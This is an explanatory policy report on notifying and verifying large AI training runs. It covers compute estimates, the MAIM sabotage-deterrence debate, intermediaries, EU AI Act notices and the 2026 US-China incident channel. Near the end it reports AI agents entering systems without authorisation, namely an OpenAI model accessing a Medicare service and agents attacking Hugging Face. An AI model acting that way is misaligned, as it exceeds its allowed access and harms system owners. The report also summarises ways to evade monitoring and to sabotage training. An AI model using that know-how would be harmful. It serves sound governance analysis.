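# Neutral intermediaries for notifying and verifying large AI training runs

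## Training runs, notices, clearances and intermediaries

A neutral intermediary for AI training runs is a third party that rival states or companies accept as a go-between when one of them trains a large AI model. At its simplest, it passes on notice that a run is under way or about to start. A more ambitious intermediary might also check the notice, keep the developer's secrets, grant or refuse clearance for the run, and settle complaints. Most of the precedents come from arms control, where states warn each other of missile launches and admit inspectors to their nuclear plants. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and the firms that rent out computing power check the notice before they give access to the chips. The brief presents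 the views of the Board's scientists, not UN policy.

A state can give notice of a training run without asking permission, whereas clearance requires the other side, or a body acting for both, to agree that the run may go ahead on stated terms. A state that would never let a rival veto its research may still be willing to tell the rival what it is doing.

### Counting a run

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets or changes them. The training software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its openly released models, distinguishes this massive first stage, pre-training, from post-training, in which the developer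 tunes the model to follow instructions and improves skills such as coding. Both stages change the parameters, so a notice that covered only pre-training would omit part of the training.

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes: individual multiplications and additions. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give two ways to estimate it. For a language model the first comes down to

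compute ≈ 2 × parameters × 3 × tokens = 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 2 is there because each parameter costs about one multiplication and one addition per token. The 3 is there because working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again as making the guess. So a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

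The second way uses the hardware, multiplying training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s do about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run above takes 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days.

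These figures are close to those of a real run. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, at 41% utilisation in the main configuration. In one 54-day stretch, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of faulty hardware, but training still made useful progress more than 90% of the time.

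The two formulas draw on different evidence. Only the developer knows the parameter and token counts for certain, but an outsider can roughly estimate chips and hours from purchases, buildings and electricity use. Someone checking a declaration can therefore calculate the total both ways and look into any difference. The outside estimate is imprecise because utilisation varies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, so an observer who knew only that 16,000 H100s had been busy for 66 days would estimate a total between 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

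The total parameter count can also mislead, because a "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters on any given token, and only those enter the formula. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, a model of this kind with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A conventional model of the same total size would have needed roughly thirty times as much compute for the same text.

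### What the count misses

Compute became the standard measure partly because a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this made compute a reasonable proxy for capability. Compute also depends on chips, which sit in buildings and can't be copied as easily as algorithms and data. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. For these reasons, some rules use compute thresholds, such as the EU's presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

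But the number of operations used in training is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because better data, architectures and algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "effective compute" as a way to adjust for this, but the adjustment requires knowing which improvements a developer has made, and developers hide them.

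Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the software reinforces the successful ones, complicates the count of operations in a different way. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six and looks a lot like ordinary use of the model from outside. Generating them also needs less traffic between chips than pre-training does, so a developer can spread the work over several sites.

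Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) divides the compute this takes between the teacher's work and the student's training, and finds the student's share relatively small. In a hypothetical but realistic case, a 400-billion-parameter teacher would use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter student would use about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to train on them. A rule that counted only the student's training would miss the teacher's generation of those tokens, which used about 17 times as much compute, as well as the compute used to train the teacher.

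Critics worry most that training thresholds miss computing at the time of use. A developer can make a finished model more capable without further training by letting it reason at length, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which needs 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one used this way. He offers no measurements for these figures, so they are best read as an illustration. He finds that the EU threshold, a since-revoked American one and the emerging British regime all attach no obligation to computation at the time of use. This kind of computing is also growing fast. Research listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity overall.

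Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first filter, and that seems right for notices as well. A FLOP count is an easy way to decide which runs must be declared, but a poor guide to how much a declared run should alarm a rival.

### Sabotage as the alternative

A rival would want to know about a large training run partly because it fears what the finished model might do for its owner. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company builds a system that can automate almost all remote work. China threatens war because it fears that the Americans will use the system to race on to far greater capabilities. To avoid war, the two governments agree on verification, mostly of American development. The scenario is not a forecast, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that writers on preventive war over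 AI disagree enormously about how likely it is. But the same paper suggests that an adversary may not need proof that it is safe, which helps the case for notices. Somewhat more confidence that nobody is about to trample it might be enough to keep it from attacking.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one state is about to build it, its rivals face either a power that might be able to disarm them or, if that state loses control, the system itself. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they will disable the project before it is finished. Since every state can foresee this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine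 of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation and that no treaty is needed to create it.

A state can act against a rival's AI project in escalating steps. The first is spying to learn what the rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which a planted or extorted insider tampers with the training data, or hackers make chips fail more often or quietly degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling or power, then missile strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities. According to the paper, a state is unlikely to escape these attacks by building underground, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in all.

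Unlike nuclear retaliation under mutual assured destruction, which follows an attack, sabotage under MAIM has to come before the outcome it is meant to prevent. The decision to sabotage therefore rests on a judgement about what a rival's computers will produce, and the theory depends on the quality of the information behind that judgement.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals' AI progress is hard to observe. Spies can most easily count chips and data centres, but progress may come from a new algorithm instead. His example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model of January 2025, which needed far less money and infrastructure than American rivals and surprised senior US policymakers. A breakthrough may also happen faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and the work is spread over many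 laboratories and sites. Spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its work, so monitoring can itself increase tensions.

Governments could then overreact or react too late. Washington might see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model architecture and respond too late. A government that expects to miss the decisive moment has a reason to strike early, so the risk of the second mistake makes the first more likely.

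Others doubt the threat itself. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI progress offers no clear line to defend because it advances in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. They add that a sabotaged project might recover and that the victim might escalate. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Better defences would not obviously help either. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

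Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who defend MAIM, reply to Arnold in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM did not create it. They propose that states agree on escalation ladders, keep discussing what they would not tolerate, and let each other verify what their data centres are being used for. On speed, they say that most projections put months to years between AI taking over AI research and the arrival of superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think that states will not pursue verification without pressure, and that the threat of sabotage provides it.

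The first part of this answer is fair, but it concedes most of Arnold's argument. If MAIM needs verification to be stable, it is unstable until that verification exists. The claim about months to years is also a forecast, and a government that distrusted it would still face Arnold's problem. The two sides hardly disagree on the narrower question of whether rivals need better information about each other's runs.

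### What a notice changes

If a government sees its rival stockpiling chips, a notice sent beforehand would give its analysts a specific account to test, stating the number of chips, the site, the purpose and the starting month. Satellite pictures and customs records that fit the account would make the alarming interpretation less plausible, and a mismatch would also be worth knowing about. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China exchange this sort of information now, including the locations of major AI data centres and updates on internal capabilities, both to judge how close the other is to something catastrophic and to prepare diplomatically for later verification.

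A notice is much less useful if nobody can check it, because a state secretly seeking dominance would send the same reassuring message.

The details that reassure an honest rival are also useful to a saboteur. Spies on the lowest rung of the MAIM ladder are trying to find out what to hit, and they could simply read it in a notice. They could also work out when to act. For the run worked out above, knowing the start date would let them identify the period of about 66 days in which they could covertly damage the training process, and the end of that period, when a thief would want to steal the finished parameters. The damage would also be hard to recognise. Meta's engineers saw nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day with no reported sabotage, so a state whose chips were failing a little more often than usual might mistake sabotage for hardware faults, or the reverse.

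How much a notice reveals depends on what the rival already knows. Sixteen thousand H100s draw about 11 megawatts before cooling, which is a lot of electricity but not unusual for a data centre. Satellite images can show the building, but they can't easily show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The notice therefore mainly adds the run's purpose and dates, which are also the sensitive details. Hendrycks and colleagues might not mind revealing them, since they want every project to stay vulnerable, but a developer deciding whether to send the notice probably would. One option is to give the rival approximate facts and leave the exact ones with an intermediary.

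### The jobs of an intermediary

The intermediary could do quite different kinds of work, and a body that is good at one kind may be bad at another. Suppose a company in one country plans the 66-day run and a rival government wants to be notified of it.

The intermediary's least demanding job is to receive the notice, record the time, and send it on. This requires no expertise, and the intermediary learns almost nothing, but it also does not check whether the notice is true.

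The intermediary could also hold secrets. The company would deposit the model's design or the site's exact location under seal, and the intermediary would open the file only in circumstances that both sides had agreed on. This role requires good security more than good judgement, because an office that holds several rivals' plans is an attractive target for break-ins.

An intermediary needs access and skill to check declarations. It might count chips, read power meters, or rerun samples of the computation to see whether they match what the company declared. Under the UN Board's sketch, compute providers would do this checking.

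Granting clearance is different because the intermediary has to make a decision. A refusal means the owner can't use thousands of expensive chips as planned, and a wrong approval could be far worse, so both sides will want to know in advance what the criteria are and who applies them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require each state to report larger runs on its territory, including those by its companies, to a technical body before they start. It would also require approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

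Finally, somebody may have to judge disputes. For example, a rival government's satellites might show twice as many trucks as the notice implied, while the company says they carried air conditioners, and both governments might want a ruling. Judging the dispute only works if they have agreed beforehand to respect a ruling they dislike.

One organisation can take on several of these roles. Heim and colleagues, whose argument Ansari summarises, would have compute providers act as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. But the roles can conflict. If one body is both judge and keeper of secrets, it has promised not to reveal the evidence a judge would normally cite to explain a ruling, so the losing side has to take its word.

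### What "neutral" can mean

People use the word for at least three arrangements, and they fail in different ways.

In everyday use, a neutral intermediary is one with no stake in the outcome, and for AI such a party is hard to find. Few governments are indifferent to who leads in AI, and those that are may lack the engineers to check a training run. The UN Board concedes that it can be hard to identify a third party that everyone trusts, so it looks to verification devices inside the computing hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could read a company's code on site and release only a verdict. Devices and AI systems have no stake of their own, but each side would want to be sure that the other had not left a back door in them. The technology is also unsettled. The Board reports expert estimates for hardware that would be useful between states, ranging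 from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

An intermediary may also be neutral because it depends on both sides for money, trade or security, and would lose about as much by cheating either. Such a body can have expertise because it does not have to come from outside the industry, but it may stop being neutral if its stakes in the two sides become unequal. Most compute providers would not qualify, because they earn their money from the developers they would be checking and answer to the laws of one government.

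The remaining possibility is joint control by the rivals. Nobody has to be impartial, because each side's people watch the other's. The draft treaty's paired inspectors work this way, and so would the "neutral data centers" that the UN Board mentions, which the parties would build and guard together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make pessimistic assumptions and still think that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years of serious effort. One scheme they consider workable includes a mutually verified data centre. Joint control suits parties who trust no outsider, but either party can halt the work, and each gets its own people close to the other's secrets.

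### Hotlines and satellites

Rivals can also do without an intermediary. A direct line between two governments is faster, and no third party can leak what passes over it. But a government cannot use the line to place details in safekeeping without revealing them to its rival, and nobody can vouch for it when the other side suspects a lie.

National technical means are a state's own methods of monitoring another state from outside, without its cooperation. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, electricity records, customs data and financial intelligence. For each, they give a way to evade it: burying the data centre, keeping the staff small and secretive, building next to a power plant, making chips at home or using old ones, and buying through shell companies. Even without evasion, electricity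 use gives only a coarse estimate of FLOP, which may reveal a very large violation but miss a smaller one.

States would still need these methods if they had an intermediary, because a body that inspects only declared runs cannot find undeclared ones. The company with the 66-day run can file an accurate notice and pass every check while running something else in a building it never declared.

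## The EU's notification duty for large models

The European Union already collects notices about large training runs, though it does so to regulate a market rather than to reassure rivals. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a company that trains a large enough model for the European market must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office handles the notices. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply since 2 August 2026.

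In the Commission's online edition of the Act, with amendments up to July 2026, Article 51 defines the models that need a notice and Article 52 sets out the procedure. The duty falls on the "provider", which is the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. The duty applies wherever the company is based, so American and Chinese developers must give the same notice if they offer their models in the EU.

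### When the duty begins

The Act's extra obligations apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test that before the model exists, so Article 51 presumes that any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total has such capabilities. The 66-day run in the previous section would pass this threshold after about 18 days. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission has the power to adjust it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2026.

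The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known that it will". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run, since they have to reserve chips well in advance and can work out the total before they start. An estimate above 10²⁵ FLOP starts the two-week period. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep tracking the total for as long as it works on the model. If it planned 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and later decided to add 3 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, that decision would trigger the notice.

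This reading is a little wider than the law. Article 52 refers to knowing that the model will cross the threshold, while under the guidelines a provider should give notice if it can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". A company with unsettled plans might dispute the wider reading. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

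Even on the Commission's reading, a developer doesn't have to give notice before training begins. It could finish its compute estimate, start training the next day and notify the Commission two weeks later. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, well before the notice was due.

The notice also concerns a model rather than a training run. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that view, a company that has notified the Commission about a model need not do so again under Article 52 if it trains that model much further. Another company that modifies the model may have to notify the Commission if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original.

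### What a developer has to count

The Commission accepts estimates made with either method described in the previous section, from parameters and tokens or from chips and hours. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to a lower-precision format. As a general rule, the total includes all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities before release.

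The general rule counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The same reasoning would presumably apply to failed attempts in reinforcement learning. If a developer merges several models into one, it adds up the compute used to train each.

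Developers may leave out safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, and exploratory research that contributes only what the engineers learn from it. They may also leave out the training of the teacher model in distillation and of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning.

The last exemption matters for the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The student's total would include the compute used for its own training and for generating the teacher's text, together about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, even though training the teacher might have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer put the teacher's text online for anyone to use, the compute used to generate it would not count either, because the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data on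 the grounds that developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

The estimate may also be wrong by up to 30% in either direction, provided the developer documents its method and assumptions. The actual total for a declared 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore be between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10²⁵. As the previous section showed, an outsider who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could make a slightly more accurate estimate. Near the threshold, a developer could estimate 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith, send no notice, and use almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. This margin of error is tolerable for a regulator sorting models into two classes, but an inspector comparing a declaration with power meter readings would want a smaller one.

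### The notice and the Commission's answer

According to the guidelines, the notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how the developer arrived at it. A description based on hardware would reveal the number of chips and the hours, but the guidelines don't ask for the site, starting date or purpose of the run, the details that would most help a worried rival or a saboteur.

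A provider can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof and must supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises describing the architecture, the number of parameters, the training techniques and how the data was selected. A provider that wants an exemption therefore reveals far more than one that accepts the classification. Promising good safeguards doesn't help its case, because the Commission considers a dangerous model to pose a systemic risk even with safeguards.

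The Commission then decides whether the argument "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and must give reasons either way. Before rejecting the argument, it sends the provider a draft of the decision, hears the provider's objections and gives the provider access to the file. While the Commission decides, the provider must meet the obligations for systemic-risk models: testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. If the Commission accepts the argument, these obligations end when it informs the provider. But the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse an acceptance that was based on misleading information.

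Such arguments may become easier to win, because a model is compared with the most advanced models at the time. As the largest training runs grow, more models above 10²⁵ FLOP will fall short of the leaders, until the Commission raises the threshold.

The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk class when nobody has declared it, or when it is below the threshold but just as capable as models above it. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The provider of a model below the threshold can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

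### Secrecy, fines and the requests of August 2026

Providers send their notices through EU SEND, a platform that protects the confidentiality and authenticity of submissions, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and public security when handling what it learns from supervising providers. The main exception is Article 52, which requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models without revealing trade secrets. As of early October 2026, neither the list nor a count of notices received appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how well companies are complying.

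Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines under Article 101. It can fine a provider for failure to notify alone. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers give the Commission some means of checking a notice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computing resources and energy consumption among what providers must document and hand over on request, and the AI Office could compare both with the declared FLOP. But the guidelines list no power to inspect a data centre, so the AI Office would rely mostly on the company's own documents. To learn of undeclared models, the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints.

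The AI Office first used its new powers within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the others, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the training-data questions alone, but cash.ch's *Brüssel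 fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports more than 30 for both sets together, which is closer to Virkkunen's figures.

Her figure of 10 companies is the best available hint of how many developers should be sending notices. None of these accounts mentions a question about a missing or inaccurate notice, so the duty to notify has not yet been publicly tested.

### The American rule of 2023

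The United States briefly had its own reporting rule. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Commerce. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The general threshold was ten times the European one, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model would have been well below it.

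American reports were to contain much more than European notices. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it against intruders, who held the trained model's parameters, and how the model had performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports on runs that companies planned for the following six months, which would have given it more warning than the EU's two-week rule guarantees.

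That proposal was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A rival government that relied on such reports would have lost them immediately. Changing the EU's rule takes longer, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to amend the Act.

### The AI Office as a go-between

The AI Office partly resembles the intermediary described in the previous section. American and Chinese companies must both notify it, and it must keep their secrets and has some power to check what they declare. Virkkunen confirmed that the August requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to Chinese companies.

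But the AI Office is a regulator, and it passes nothing on to rival states. Articles 51 and 52 give the US and Chinese governments no way to learn what each other's companies have declared. If the Commission publishes its list of systemic-risk models, both governments will be able to see which models are on it, but probably not when or where their developers trained them.

The two governments might not want the Commission to do more. Virkkunen also told reporters that the most important thing was to speed up Europe's own models, so that Europe doesn't have to depend on American or Chinese ones. That goal makes the Commission an awkward choice to hold competitors' plans, even if it guards them well. Its relations with American developers are already tense, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

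A provider also does not need clearance to train a model. The run can continue while the Commission considers the provider's argument, and the Commission's decision determines which obligations apply. The Commission's strongest remedy is withdrawal from the market, which stops a company from selling the model in Europe but leaves the parameters on the company's computers. This does little to reassure a rival that fears what the owner could do with the model itself.

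The AI Office may never be notified of the training runs that would most worry a rival. A developer does not have to notify the Office of a model that it clearly keeps out of the EU market. The guidelines cover models that a company uses purely internally only if they are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. An American or Chinese company that used a model solely to speed up its own research at home would probably fall outside the rule. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

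## The incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. One government would alert the other with no third party in between, whereas the EU has companies send notices to a regulator. The channel does not cover planned training runs, and the two sides have yet to settle most of the details. It could still become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises, according to Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who is quoted in The Straits Times article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

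### From proposal to summit

President Trump and President Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The talks did not cover American export controls on AI chips, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

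The proposal came at an awkward time, twelve days after three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless, and its first public account of the Manhattan talks did not address the proposed channel.

China accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another round in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same channel but said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement still called it AI. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before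 the first AI crisis*, so the public has the two statements but no joint text.

Bessent said a little more on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, he confirmed that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

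On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

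The details of the channel were left to officials. They scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group.

Trade officials run the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said the first round took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent and He led it. This gives the channel senior sponsors who meet often, but it also ties the channel to a trade truce that lasts only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI alerts would also be fighting over tariffs and chips.

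### What the two sides have left open

So far the governments have publicly agreed on little except that the channel should exist. Bessent wants alerts to be swift, but neither side has published a deadline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

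People close to the Chinese negotiators have much the same list. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to someone on the Chinese side before the November round. Its article, republished by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says the two countries still have to define what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share.

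The article also calls for rules for dealing with a side that fails to report. This would make reporting an obligation, which goes further than Bessent's public description, in which either side should be able to send a warning. An obligation would be hard to enforce over a direct line because, without a third party, the accusing government would also have to judge whether an incident had happened and whether the other government had known about it.

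Neither government has said what would stay secret. A useful alert might include the network addresses a runaway AI agent was using, the systems it had entered and the method it used. These details would help the other country's defenders, but they would also show what the sender's model can do. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the channel could be useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

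### Incidents but not training runs

The incident channel does almost nothing to reassure a rival that fears another state's superintelligence, because that rival should worry most about a training run that succeeds. If the 66-day run in the earlier example went smoothly, its owner's government would have nothing to report. The rival would not learn the run's size, purpose, or start and finish dates.

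An incident alert could still reveal training by accident. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If the model had entered a Chinese system instead, Beijing might have first learned of the exercise officially from an American alert. A government that learned of a rival's training only when something went wrong would get a rather frightening picture of it.

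The government receiving the alert would also have to believe it. Christopher LaRoche points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese electricity company, Washington could tell Beijing that this was an accident and that the American company was shutting the agents down. But Washington could send the same message if it had ordered the intrusion. Chinese engineers could check whether the intrusion stopped, but not whether anyone had ordered it, because the evidence would be in the American company's instructions and logs.

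The alert could still be evidence of good faith. If it reached the Chinese before they had noticed anything and helped them remove the agents, an attacker would lose its advantage by sending it, and so would be less likely to do so. An alert that arrived only after they had discovered the agents would be much weaker evidence. Speed therefore matters for credibility as well as for limiting damage, and the governments have not yet agreed on a deadline.

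### What should trigger an alert

Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Recent examples include the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan expects the two sides to set a higher threshold and concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident.

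The difference would affect how often the two governments use the line. An intrusion like the Australian one, in which OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed, would meet Triolo's test if it happened in China, but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give officials practice and a record of how the other side behaves. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without notifications, nobody can build up the cases needed to understand how the risks are changing. But each alert reveals a failure to a rival, so governments may prefer a threshold high enough to avoid most of the embarrassment.

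Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have an obvious reason to report accidents but would be unlikely to report their own attacks, though they might warn each other about attacks by criminals. Sisson says news of an incident affecting the command and control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. A channel run by technical staff would therefore need a fast way to reach the leaders, and the staff would have to decide during an emergency when to use it.

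### What the governments know themselves

Triolo would have technical staff run the channel, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Before that, he says, both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, think domestic reporting is the more urgent problem. They write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading American and Chinese companies do not currently give their governments the information the channel would need.

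No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September does not require reports to regulators or set deadlines for them. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for companies to report intrusions and other incidents, but it is not a regulator and can only recommend them. The main federal body for testing AI, a Commerce Department centre known as CAISSI, has a budget of $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released only one.

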